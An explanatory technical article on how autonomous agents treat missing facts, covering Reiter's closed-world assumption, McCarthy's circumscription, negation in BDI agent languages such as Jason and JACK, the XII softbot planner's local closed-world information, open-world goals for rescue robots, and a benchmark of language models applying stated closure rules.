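# Closed-world assumptions and unanticipated novelty in autonomous agents

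## What a closed-world agent takes for granted

An autonomous agent is a program, often one that controls a machine, that pursues a goal without a person directing each step. Many agents choose their actions by consulting a model of their surroundings, which lists the things that exist, the facts that hold and the changes that actions bring about. Designers supply most of that model before the agent starts work, and they always leave something out. How the agent treats what is missing depends on which assumption it uses. Under the *closed-world assumption*, it treats any statement that it cannot derive from what it holds as false. Under the *open-world assumption*, a statement stays unknown if the agent can neither derive nor refute it. Researchers on databases and logic formalized the closed-world assumption in the 1970s, for sound practical reasons, and designers of planners and agent languages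 adopted it.

### The parts of an agent and its model

A hospital courier robot might drive at 1.5 m/s, brake at 1.5 m/s², and start braking when its sensor detects an obstacle 1.0 m ahead. Stopping from full speed takes v²/2a = 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m, so the robot stops 0.25 m short of the obstacle. Its map contains three rooms, each of which opens onto a single corridor. Apart from its own position, the robot can record only whether a place is blocked.

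The robot keeps such records in a *belief base*, the store of facts and rules that an agent program consults when it chooses what to do. In their survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020) found that in most agent programming languages the belief base is a conjunction of ground positive literals, which are plain statements about named things, with no variables and no "not". Such a belief base can contain blocked(room2), but not "room 2 is not blocked" or "room 2 or room 3 is blocked".

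A *BDI agent* is programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it pursues with its actions. The scheme goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planning agents. The formal model in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) has four parts: the possible states, the robot's current beliefs, its goals, and a library of plan templates. When an event such as a new delivery request occurs, the robot searches the library for a plan that fits.

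Other agents compute a plan from scratch, which requires a *planning domain*. It lists objects, predicates (the properties and relations that objects can have) and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The agent also needs an initial state and a goal. The courier's objects are its three rooms and the corridor. The preconditions of move(corridor, room3) are that the robot is in the corridor and room 3 is not blocked. Its effect is that the robot is in room 3. If the robot starts in room 1, nothing is blocked and the goal is to be in room 3, it can get there in two moves.

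Engineers also need an *environment model*, a description of how the world may behave, which they use to plan for, test or verify the agent. The courier robot's model includes the four places, the effect of every move, and the braking figure of 1.5 m/s². Any proof about the robot holds only if the world behaves in a way the model allows.

### Reiter's closed-world assumption

The standard definition comes from the logician Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a workshop paper published the following year. Reiter began with an airline timetable, which lists the flights that exist. A reader who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities, although this is not stated anywhere in the timetable.

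Reiter turned this habit into a rule. Let KB be a knowledge base, and let a *ground atom* be any simple positive statement that combines a predicate with named objects. Then

CWA(KB) = KB ∪ { ¬A : A is a ground atom and KB ⊭ A }

where "KB ⊭ A" means that A does not follow from KB. For every ground atom that the knowledge base does not entail, the rule adds the atom's negation.

Reiter's example has four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom: a teaches A, b teaches B, c teaches C, and a also teaches B. Who does not teach B? Under the open-world assumption the answer is nobody, because the records do not prove that any particular teacher doesn't teach B. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is c and d, which is what a person would say. To get that answer under the open-world assumption, somebody would have to enter the missing negative facts by hand.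 There are eight of these and only four positive facts, and the imbalance grows with the domain. Reiter's main motive was to avoid having to store the negative facts.

The rule also makes search easier. To find everything that satisfies "P or R" in a closed world, a program can collect the Ps and the Rs separately, then merge the two sets. This method misses answers in an open world. If the only known fact is "a is P or R", then a belongs in the answer, but neither "a is P" nor "a is R" can be proved. Reiter also proved that closed-world answers are always definite, so a query never returns "either c or d" without determining which.

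Reiter was explicit that these gains depend on a strong premise, since leaving negative facts out of the store presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the school's registrar did not know whether a teaches C, the convention would be illegitimate, because it would turn the registrar's ignorance into a denial. Reiter thought the premise was warranted in most applications. It surely is for an airline's record of its own flights, because the airline decides which flights exist, but a robot has no such control over which corridors are clear.

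The rule can also contradict what the knowledge base already contains. Suppose a nurse reports that room 2 or room 3 is blocked and cannot remember which. Write p for blocked(room2) and q for blocked(room3), so that KB = {p ∨ q}. The report does not entail p, since q alone might be true, and for the same reason it does not entail q. The rule therefore adds both ¬p and ¬q, which gives

{ p ∨ q, ¬p, ¬q }

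No situation satisfies all three statements. A consistent report has become an inconsistent belief base, from which classical logic permits any conclusion whatever.

Reiter proved that this cannot happen to a consistent knowledge base made of *Horn clauses*, which are clauses with at most one positive literal. "Every supplier of a part supplies its subparts" has that form, and "p or q" does not. Reiter credits Maarten van Emden with a way to see the difference, which is to take only the atoms common to every set of atoms that would make the knowledge base true. If the knowledge base is Horn and consistent, these common atoms also make it true. For "p or q", the sets are {p}, {q} and {p, q}, which have no atom in common, and the empty set does not make "p or q" true. Agent belief bases that hold only positive ground facts are Horn by construction, so they avoid the contradiction, but they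 cannot store the nurse's report.

### Four closures

In database theory, the term "closed-world" covers several assumptions. Reiter's *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory* (1984) distinguishes three: that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist, that different names denote different individuals, and that a relation holds only where the database implies it. The unique-names assumption rarely causes trouble for a courier robot, but the other two do. A program that acts in a changing world also needs two more assumptions, one about its vocabulary and one about the events that can occur. These four closures, which exclude unique names, can fail separately and in different ways.

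*Closure of facts* is Reiter's rule that whatever is absent is false. It reduces what the program has to store and what people have to tell it. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes an electrical diagnosis system whose user reports only the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that are broken. The system takes every other switch to be down and every other breaker to be sound. This works as long as the user has checked the switches they don't mention. (Agent languages get a similar effect through *negation as failure*, which counts "not p" as satisfied when the attempt to prove p fails.) An unreported blockage makes the assumption false. If a ward manager shuts room 3 for cleaning and tells nobody, the robot plans its delivery as though the room were open, because its belief base lacks the entry blocked(room3). The robot already has every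 symbol it needs to describe the situation correctly.

*Closure of objects* concerns what exists. Reiter (1977), in *Deductive Question-Answering on Relational Data Bases*, wrote it as the *domain closure axiom*:

∀x (x = c₁ ∨ x = c₂ ∨ … ∨ x = cₙ)

In other words, only the n named things exist, so "all" refers to just those things. Reiter illustrated the axiom's effect with a database of one constant, a, and one fact, P(a, a). Without the axiom, we cannot prove that a stands in the relation P to everything, because there might be a second object to which a does not stand in that relation. With the axiom, we can check a universal statement by going through a finite list of objects. Reiter also proved that questions of the form "is there an x such that …" get the same answers with or without the axiom, so the axiom matters for claims about all objects.

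The courier robot tests "nothing is blocked" by checking each of the four places on its map. An unlisted trolley parked against the corridor wall violates the assumption that the robot's list of objects is complete. All four checks may still give correct results, since the corridor is passable, but the robot may meet an object that none of its general statements cover. Databases can represent partly unknown objects. Reiter (1983), in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases*, handled "some supplier provides part 3, identity unknown" by giving that supplier a new name and leaving open whether it was one of the known suppliers. But this method requires someone to know that the unknown supplier exists, and nobody has told the robot about the trolley.

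*Closure of vocabulary* limits the kinds of things and relations the model can describe. The formal languages in Reiter's 1983 paper have finitely many constants and predicates, as do practical planning domains. A finite vocabulary keeps the set of possible states finite, and small if the designer includes few terms. The courier can be in four places, and each place is either blocked or not, which makes 4 × 2⁴ = 64 states. Adding a predicate for whether each place is wet would multiply that number by 16, to 1,024. So a designer has good reason to leave out whatever seems irrelevant to the task.

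A wet floor breaks the closure of vocabulary, and the closed-world rule does not apply to it. The rule adds the negation of every atom that the agent can write down but not derive. The courier cannot write wet(corridor), so the rule does not add "the corridor is not wet", and the robot has no belief, true or false, about whether the floor is wet. The harm comes through the braking figure, which somebody measured on a dry floor. Water can reduce the robot's actual braking below that figure without making any entry in the belief base wrong.

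*Closure of events* is the assumption that nothing changes except through the effects that the model lists. Without it, a designer would have to state everything that each action leaves unchanged. The courier has six possible moves, in and out of each room, and eight atoms to track, four for its position and four for blockages. Each move changes two atoms and leaves six unchanged, so the designer would have to write 36 statements such as "moving from room 1 to the corridor does not unblock room 3". AI researchers call this the *frame problem*. The assumption also greatly reduces the planner's search. When only the courier's own moves change anything, each move from a known state leads to exactly one next state, so the planner does not have to consider what else might happen in the meantime.

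A door that closes by itself violates the assumption that the world changes only through actions in the agent's model. When the robot leaves room 1, the door of room 3 is open, and the robot correctly believes that room 3 is not blocked. The door swings shut while the robot is in the corridor, so the belief is false by the time the robot arrives, and no action in the model accounts for the change. The error doesn't come from a missing report or an inadequate vocabulary, since "blocked" describes a shut door well enough.

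### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that no list of an action's preconditions would ever be long enough, so even a careful designer could not avoid these problems by listing more of them. In *Circumscription* (1980), he named this difficulty the *qualification problem* and illustrated it with a rowing boat. A person can use the boat to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and of matching size. A designer can add further conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

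McCarthy's longer example is the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two, with the cannibals never outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The usual computer representation reduces each state to three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The task is to get from 331 to 000, which can be done in eleven crossings. McCarthy then imagines a solver who proposes to walk upstream and use a bridge. The puzzle does not mention a bridge, but it does not exclude one either. If bridges are forbidden, the solver suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the official solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. The bridge violates the assumption that the only objects are those in the puzzle, and the sea monster also violates the same assumption about events.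 The three-number representation excludes both possibilities before the search begins, although nothing in the English text of the puzzle justifies doing so.

McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, is a rule for conjecturing that the things which provably have some property are the only things that have it. Let A(P) be the known facts about a property P, and let Φ stand for any candidate description. The rule is

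A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

If Φ fits everything known about P, and everything that is Φ is also P, then everything that is P is also Φ. For example, given that A, B and C are blocks, we can let P be "is a block" and Φ be "is A, B or C", and conclude that there are no other blocks. If we then learn that D is a block, we have to withdraw that conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic* because new facts can remove old conclusions, which never happens in ordinary deduction.

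Circumscription handles the nurse's report better than Reiter's rule does. It turns "room 2 or room 3 is blocked" into "exactly one room is blocked" without producing a contradiction. This still goes beyond the nurse's report, since she didn't rule out that both rooms are blocked.

To represent actions, McCarthy proposed that the designer write that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and then circumscribe the things that prevent it. If the known facts don't imply a leak or a missing oar, the program concludes that the boat is usable. This requires adding an odd category to the model, "something that may prevent the use of the boat", which McCarthy admitted would be technically and philosophically awkward. He did not think probabilities would remove the need for this approach. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of bridges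 or sea monsters, so they usually haven't defined the set of possibilities to which they could assign probabilities.

McCarthy distinguished puzzles from real life. By convention, nothing relevant to a puzzle exists beyond what its text and common sense supply, so circumscription can serve as a rule of inference. Someone who met the six travellers on a real riverbank would treat the result of circumscription as a hypothesis. A program can do the same, and either carry out its plan at once or first look for further facts that might change the plan. If the courier looked further, it would find the closed room and perhaps the trolley. It would find the wet floor only if the designer had given it some way to record one, even just as an unnamed "something" that interferes with braking.

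## How agent belief bases treat missing facts

A BDI agent consults its belief base whenever it chooses a plan, so how it treats missing facts affects what it does next. In many agent languages, a plan can run because the agent has no belief that an obstacle exists. The usual test for a negative condition gives the same result whether the agent checked and found nothing or never checked. Some languages offer a second test that distinguishes these cases, but it requires more sensing, storage and programming.

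### How an interpreter tests a plan

AgentSpeak is a language for BDI agents that Anand Rao proposed in 1996, and Jason is a widely used interpreter for an extended version of it. Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge (2007), in *Programming Multi-Agent Systems in AgentSpeak Using Jason*, give every plan three parts:

```
triggering_event : context <- body
```

The triggering event is a change that the plan handles, such as a new goal or a new belief. The context is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and the body lists actions and subgoals. In each cycle, Jason reads the agent's sensors, updates the belief base, receives messages and selects one event. It retrieves every plan whose trigger matches that event and keeps those whose context holds in the belief base. It then picks one of these plans, adds it to the agent's intentions, and carries out one step of one intention.

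To test a positive condition p, the interpreter looks for a matching belief or tries to derive one from its rules. Under negation as failure, the condition "not p" succeeds if the same search ends without a proof of p. The interpreter doesn't check whether anyone has tried to find out about p. An example plan in Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge's material sends an agent to examine a rock if "not battery_charge(low)" holds. If the battery gauge has failed and delivers no readings, the belief base contains nothing about a low charge, and the agent sets off just as it would with a full battery.

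A search can also fail because the fact is stored under a different name. *Programming Marbel Agents* (Hindriks, 2022) teaches a rule-based agent language by having the reader build a program that stacks blocks. The program's rules represent the table as "0", but it appears as "table" in the simulator's reports, so the reader's first query for towers finds none, even though every block's position is in the database. If a plan had required that there be no towers, the program would have treated that condition as met.

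Negation as failure also cannot find objects, only check ones it is given. Marbel uses the logic language Prolog, in which a programmer can write that X is clear if X is a block and nothing is on X. The first condition supplies a block, and the second checks it. If the conditions are reversed, the query "which blocks are clear?" fails whenever anything is on anything else, because Prolog checks "nothing is on X" before X stands for a particular block. An agent can therefore establish an absence only for objects it already lists.

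### Four tests and three states of belief

Jason also has *strong negation*, written ~p, which is an explicit belief that p is false. A programmer can combine the two kinds of negation, which makes four possible tests. Their results depend on what the agent believes:

| The agent believes | p | ~p | not p | not ~p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |
| ~p | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
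| neither | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

"Not p" succeeds in both of the last two rows, so it cannot distinguish an absence the agent has checked from one it hasn't. The test ~p succeeds only when the agent holds a negative belief, and "not p and not ~p" succeeds only when it holds no belief either way.

Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz gave logic programs both kinds of negation in 1991. The *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024) describes their reading, in which a set of positive and negative statements represents an agent's state of belief. The agent considers some states of affairs possible and others impossible. If it believes ~blocked(corridor), the corridor is clear in every state of affairs it considers possible. If we know only that it does not believe blocked(corridor), the corridor is clear in at least one of them. A plan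 with the context "not blocked(corridor)" can thus run whenever the agent cannot rule out that the corridor is clear, which is a weak reason to enter it.

### The courier's plan, written twice

Suppose the hospital courier robot is in room 1 with a delivery for room 3. A porter has left a bed across the corridor just outside the door and has told nobody. With negation as failure, the plan for entering the corridor is

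```
+!enter(corridor) : not blocked(corridor)
   <- move(room1, corridor).
```

The new goal enter(corridor) triggers the plan. The interpreter searches for blocked(corridor) and finds nothing, so "not blocked(corridor)" succeeds and the robot drives out. If its obstacle sensor detects the bed at the full range of 1.0 m, the robot stops 0.25 m short of it, perhaps blocking the doorway. If the door frame hides the bed until the robot is 0.5 m away, a robot at full speed will hit it, because it needs 0.75 m to stop.

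With strong negation, the programmer writes three plans:

```
+!enter(corridor) : ~blocked(corridor)
   <- move(room1, corridor).

+!enter(corridor) : blocked(corridor)
   <- wait; !enter(corridor).

+!enter(corridor) : not blocked(corridor) & not ~blocked(corridor)
   <- look(corridor); !enter(corridor).
```

At first the robot has no belief about the corridor, so the first two contexts fail and the third succeeds. The robot looks out from the doorway. Its camera shows the bed, the program adds blocked(corridor), and the plan's last step posts the goal again. Now only the second plan is applicable, so the robot waits. If the corridor had been empty, the program would have added ~blocked(corridor) and the robot would have gone ahead.

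Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge use the same pattern for an agent about to leave home with no belief about whether it is raining. One plan opens the curtains and another asks the agent's mother. Both have the same context, so both are applicable, and the interpreter chooses between them with a selection function that the programmer can replace. The courier could likewise ask the ward manager. It would also need a limit on attempts, because if someone is blocking the camera, looking may produce neither belief, and the third plan will repeat indefinitely.

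### Choices in other agent languages

JACK, a commercial BDI language based on Java, makes the programmer choose how each relation treats missing facts. Agent Oriented Software's *JACK Intelligent Agents Agent Manual* (2005) describes two classes of "beliefset", its term for a stored relation. A ClosedWorld beliefset stores only true entries and treats any other entry as false. The manual's example is the position of the pieces on a chessboard. An OpenWorld beliefset stores both true and false entries and treats any other entry as unknown. The example here is a detective who has not identified the murderer but has ruled out Ms Scarlet, and so stores "Ms Scarlet is the murderer" as a false entry. JACK raises an error if a program tries to add a false entry to a ClosedWorld beliefset. It also raises an error if a program tries to add an entry marked "unknown" to either kind, so an agent can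 represent ignorance only by storing nothing.

In Brahms, a language for simulating agents at work, a modeller can represent an agent's ignorance explicitly. Ejenta's documentation for the language lists "unknown" among the values that an attribute can take in a belief, alongside numbers and text. A modeller could start the courier with the belief that the corridor's status is unknown. Brahms also separates beliefs, which each belong to one agent, from facts, which describe the simulated world and which any agent can detect. The modeller can block the corridor in the world while the courier still believes its status is unknown, and then observe how long the courier takes to find out.

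In the agent language GOAL, agents choose actions by comparing their beliefs with their goals. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, which describes the original design, distinguishes believing "not p" from not believing p. An agent's beliefs are sentences of propositional logic, and the agent believes whatever follows from them in classical logic. Believing "not p" therefore requires a proof that p is false, while not believing p requires only the lack of a proof of p. Hindriks (2009), in *Programming Rational Agents in GOAL*, uses Prolog for the beliefs instead. A programmer can still write both conditions, but they always agree for a plain statement about named objects, because Prolog's "not" is negation as failure. Hindriks warns that the rule for a clear block is correct only if the agent's beliefs about the blocks are complete. GOAL does not depend on Prolog, so a programmer who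 needs the distinction could in principle use another logic for the beliefs.

### What explicit unknowns cost

An agent that distinguishes false from unknown has to obtain and store information about which statements are false, work that Reiter's rule was meant to avoid. In the JACK manual's example, a relation records that a tie is blue, not green and not red. An OpenWorld beliefset has three entries for this, while a ClosedWorld one would need only the first.

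Sensing that something is false can be harder than storing that fact. Many sensors report only what they detect, so before the courier can believe ~blocked(corridor), a programmer must write code that infers there is no obstacle when the camera has scanned the corridor and detected none. This is another inference from absence, now made in the perception software. It is a better one because it requires the robot to have looked, but it is only as reliable as the camera. If the camera misses a glass door, the robot adds ~blocked(corridor) to its beliefs and drives into the door.

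An agent with both kinds of belief can also contradict itself. Jason labels each belief with its source, and Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge give an example of a belief base in which a box is blue according to another agent and red according to the agent's own perception. The courier could similarly hold ~blocked(corridor) from a porter's message and blocked(corridor) from its camera. Both "not" tests then fail, so the plan that sends it to look is not applicable, even though this is when a second look would help most. The plans for driving and for waiting are both applicable, and the robot follows whichever one the interpreter selects. Programmers using Jason can write their own revision function to settle such conflicts. JACK automatically deletes the older belief when a contradictory one arrives, which keeps the beliefset consistent but lets a mistaken message from a porter erase what the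 robot has just seen.

Negative beliefs also go out of date. If the robot stores ~blocked(corridor) at 9:00 and the porter leaves the bed there at 9:10, the strong test still succeeds at 9:20 if the robot hasn't looked again. To prevent this, the programmer has to attach a time to the belief and delete it after a set period, which means estimating how long a hospital corridor will stay clear. A shorter period reduces the risk of acting on an outdated belief but makes the robot check the corridor more often.

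Every plan that depends on an uncertain fact needs a branch for when that fact is unknown, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three yes-or-no conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, or 3³ = 27 if each can also be unknown. Many combinations can share a plan, so a programmer will rarely write 27, but the programmer must still decide which unknown the robot should resolve first and when it should stop trying.

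None of this helps with a fact that the program cannot express, because an agent can represent something as explicitly unknown only if somebody thought to write the question into the program. The third courier plan runs when the agent has no belief about blocked(corridor), because the programmer named that atom in the plan's context. The courier has no symbol for a wet floor, so no plan can send it to check for one. The same limit is visible in Marbel, where programmers must declare the predicates that a program uses but does not define, and an agent receives only the kinds of report that its definition subscribes to.

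### Where absence does mean falsity

Negation as failure is the right test when an agent has a complete record of the relevant facts. Suppose the courier robot logs every parcel it delivers, and nothing else can deliver its parcels. If the log has no entry for parcel 7, the robot has not delivered it. A plan that treated the delivery as unknown would needlessly send the robot back to the ward to ask. A chess program also has a complete record of the board. In Hindriks's block-stacking example, the agent sees the whole table and only its own gripper moves anything. If an agent could not keep track of the complete arrangement, he writes, the programmer might have to revise or discard the rule for clear blocks.

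A programmer therefore needs to be able to close some predicates and leave others open. JACK allows this through its two classes of beliefset. In logic programs with both negations, a single rule does the same work:

¬p(x) ← not p(x)

This rule makes p(x) false whenever the program cannot derive it. The courier's programmer could include the rule for "delivered" and omit it for "blocked". Planning researchers use the term *local closed-world information* for a record that the agent's knowledge is complete for one class of facts.

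### Language models and stated closure rules

Agents built on large language models face the same choice when they look something up in a partial record, but they have no fixed interpreter to apply a rule for absent facts. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether such models follow a rule when the prompt states it. In one scenario, a service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that Service F passed its tests but contains nothing about approval. The correct answer to whether Service F may go into production is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under a local closed-world rule, the answer is "false" if the prompt lists "may deploy" among the complete predicates, and "unknown" otherwise.

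The benchmark has 320 scenarios of this kind in eight domains, including hospital access and robotics operations. Each scenario appears under all three rules with the same facts, for a total of 960 instances. In 128 control scenarios, the recorded facts determine the answer, so the rule for missing facts makes no difference. In the other 192, the core scenarios, the correct answer changes with the rule. *Core switch accuracy* is the share of core scenarios in which a model answers all three versions correctly.

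Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure to follow the rule. A program that always treats absence the same way gets all 384 control instances and half of the 576 core instances right, so it scores 672/960 = 70% overall, but its core switch accuracy is zero. Belardinelli and colleagues found smaller gaps of the same kind in most of the six models they tested. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over three runs. The two "Local rule" columns cover core questions under the local rule, where the correct answer is "false" for a complete predicate and "unknown" for an open one. The last column comes from a separate test of actions.

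| Model | Overall accuracy | Core switch accuracy | Local rule, complete predicate | Local rule, open predicate | Needless asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100.0 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100.0 | 23.4 |
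| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The models had the most difficulty with the local rule. Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium answered correctly every time the predicate was open, but they often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared it complete. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that not all language models share this weakness, and the questions were probably clear. The test included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

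In Ask/Act, the test of actions, a model had to approve a request if the statement was true, deny it if false, and ask for more information if unknown. Five of the six models asked in 21 to 46 per cent of the cases where the missing fact counted as false and they should have denied the request. The courier makes the opposite error in the first version of its plan, where it treats an unchecked corridor as clear and drives on. Asking needlessly is usually the safer mistake, but an agent that does it too often wastes the time of the people it is supposed to help.

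Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small also sometimes made the classical error of answering "false" about predicates that the prompt had left open. In another test, models used one source that was complete for certain predicates and a second that was partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated missing facts as false in 30 per cent of the cases where it should have left the question open.

A third test changed the list of complete predicates during a conversation. All six models almost always revised their answers correctly when the correct answer changed. Several made mistakes when the list shrank but still included the predicate in question, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4 per cent. In all of these tests, the prompt specified which predicates or sources were complete. An agent reading a real hospital's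 records would often have to work that out itself, an ability ClosureBench does not measure.

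## Planning with unknown facts and objects

A programmer can decide before the agent starts work to close "delivered" and leave "blocked" open. An agent that senses while it plans can also close parts of its model as it goes, because some observations are exhaustive. Once the courier robot has read the full list of parcels in the post room, it knows that any parcel not on the list is not in the room, but it still knows nothing about the parcels on the wards. Researchers at the University of Washington built a planner around such observations in the early 1990s. Later work dealt with objects that nobody had listed, and several recent systems use a language model to suggest what the robot's own model might lack. Each of these methods opens one part of the model and treats some other part as complete.

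### What "all files" covers

In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) worked on a *softbot*, a software robot that pursues goals by sending commands to the Unix operating system. They found that dropping the closed-world assumption caused two problems for its planner.

Some goals cover every object of a kind, such as "write-protect all the files in the directory /tex". A classical planner replaces "all the files" with the files in its model and protects each in turn. Reiter's domain closure axiom justifies this by assuming that no other objects exist. An open-world planner can't make that assumption, so even after protecting every file in its model, it may be unable to determine whether the directory contains others.

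The other problem is knowing when to stop looking. Suppose the softbot is looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It asks the airline, which has none. Asking a travel agent about the same airline's flights is now pointless, but a planner that treats every absent fact as unknown will still try the agent, then the agent's other phone numbers. Each enquiry may need preparatory steps, so the wasted work can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

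Golden and colleagues' planner, called XII (for "eXecution and Incomplete Information"), solves both problems by recording where its knowledge is complete. It has two stores. The fact store holds plain statements, each marked true or false. The other store holds formulas of the form LCW(Φ), where LCW stands for local closed-world information. LCW(Φ) means that every true instance of Φ is already in the fact store. To find out whether a statement φ is true, XII follows three steps:

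1. If φ is in the fact store, return the value recorded there.
2. If it is not, check whether the LCW formulas imply LCW(φ). If they do, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

XII gets the formulas from sensing. The Unix command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory, including hidden ones. When the softbot runs it in /tex, XII stores the names it gets back and adds LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)), where f stands for any file. This one formula replaces infinitely many negative facts, one for each possible file that is not in the directory. XII works out the formulas from its descriptions of the commands, so programmers do not have to write them.

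### A directory that changes

Suppose /tex contains paper.tex and proofs.tex, and the softbot starts with both stores empty. It runs "ls -la", which gives each file's name and length. It then moves new.tex into the directory from elsewhere, measures its length, and compresses paper.tex. The table shows how XII would answer a query about notes.tex after each step, and whether it still has complete information about the names and lengths of the files in /tex.

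| Step | Is notes.tex in /tex? | All names known | All lengths known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | unknown | no | no |
| Run "ls -la" | false | yes | yes |
| Move new.tex into /tex | false | yes | no |
| Measure new.tex | false | yes | yes |
| Compress paper.tex | false | yes | no |

Moving new.tex into the directory causes what Golden and colleagues call *domain growth*. The directory gains a file whose length the softbot doesn't know. Compressing paper.tex causes *information loss*, because the softbot knew the file's old length but doesn't know the new one. The formula about names still holds after both steps, because the softbot moved new.tex itself and recorded the move. Moving a file out of /tex would not invalidate either formula, because the softbot would still know the lengths of the remaining files.

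XII must account for these losses while planning. If a later step depends on knowing all the lengths, XII treats a compression scheduled before that step as a threat. It can reorder the steps or make sure the file is not in /tex when the later step runs. If the file is new, XII can also measure it.

XII can sometimes achieve a goal about "all files" without listing them. For example, the command "chmod g+r *" makes every file in a directory readable by the user's group. If no such command exists, XII first plans to obtain the LCW formula and runs "ls -a". It then expands "all files" into the names it has found and plans for each one.

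An LCW formula cannot express exceptions. *PSIPLAN* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2000) illustrates the problem with a directory, /tex, that holds a postscript file, a.ps, and a file called fig whose format the agent doesn't know. The agent knows that no other file there is a postscript file. Because it can't classify fig, it cannot hold an LCW formula for "postscript files in /tex", and so it loses what it knows about the other files. Babaian and Schmolze's planner instead stores a general denial with a list of exceptions, stating that no file is a postscript file in /tex except a.ps and possibly fig. They restricted these statements to a simple logical form so that reasoning with them takes only polynomial time.

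### What the softbot gained

Golden and colleagues gave the softbot two sets of problems that involved finding and moving files, and ran each set with and without LCW. They stopped any problem that took more than 100 seconds of processor time.

| Problem set | Planner | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | with LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 |
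| | without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | with LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

In a typical file search, the softbot ran 16 unnecessary "ls" commands and 6 "pwd" commands (which report the current directory) without LCW, and no unnecessary ones with it. Keeping the second store up to date added less than 15 per cent to the computation needed to examine each plan.

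LCW saved time mostly on a few hard or impossible problems. The softbot finished every problem with LCW, but without it ran out of time on eight problems in the mixed set and one in the solvable set. If each of those nine used its full 100 seconds, they account for 800 of the 966 seconds spent without LCW on the mixed set and 100 of the 160 on the solvable set. The other 13 solvable problems then took about 60 seconds without LCW, while all 14 took 94 seconds with it. LCW helped most when the goal was unachievable, because the softbot could establish that the file it was looking for did not exist and stop searching.

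These results depend on Golden and colleagues' assumption that no hidden outside events occur, or in practice that the world changes more slowly than the planner works. If a colleague saves notes.tex in /tex a minute after the softbot runs "ls -a", the LCW formula is wrong, and nothing in XII's model will correct it. XII will continue to report that notes.tex is not there, and it will write-protect every file except that one. Their softbot relaxed the assumption by attaching expiry times to the entries in both stores, but the designer must still guess how long each entry will stay true, as with the courier's dated belief that a corridor is clear. XII therefore relaxes the closure of facts and, in part, the closure of objects, but it keeps the closure of events.

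### Objects that may or may not exist

XII can discover files it does not already know about because Unix has a command that lists them all. Robots in buildings rarely have a comparable way to list every object. *What Does a Household Robot Need To Know?*, a set of workshop slides on tidying robots, therefore restricts "all" to known objects, so the robot clears everything it knows about from every table it knows about. This is reasonable for tidying, but not for searching a building for trapped people.

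Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues (2010), in *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds*, studied a search-and-rescue robot that has to reach the end of a hallway by a deadline. On the way, its human commander tells it that the side rooms may contain injured people and asks it to report where they are. Neither the commander nor the robot knows how many injured people there are. Talamadupula and colleagues rejected three ways to keep using an ordinary closed-world planner. If the planner assumes that the world contains only the listed objects, it has no reason to send the robot into a room. The robot can't sense everything before it plans, because it wouldn't know when to stop without knowing how many objects exist. Preparing a branch for every possibility is impractical even when the number of objects is fixed.

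Their solution was the *open-world quantified goal*, which combines a goal with information about objects that the robot might find. Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, in *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, gave it five parts. In the rescue task they are:

- the type of known object to go through, here zones of the building
- the type of object to look for, here humans
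- a closure condition, which becomes true once the robot has looked for a human in that zone
- the facts that would hold of a human it found, here being injured and being in that zone
- the goal that would follow, here reporting the person, with a reward of 100

For each zone, the planner adds a placeholder to its model, representing an injured person in that zone. It can then plan as though the world were closed, sending the robot to the zone and having it report at the end. Once the robot has looked, the closure condition becomes true and the planner removes the placeholder and the facts attached to it. If the sensors detect a real person, the planner adds that person to the model as a new object. The robot also watches for doorways, and when it detects one, the planner adds a room and a route into it.

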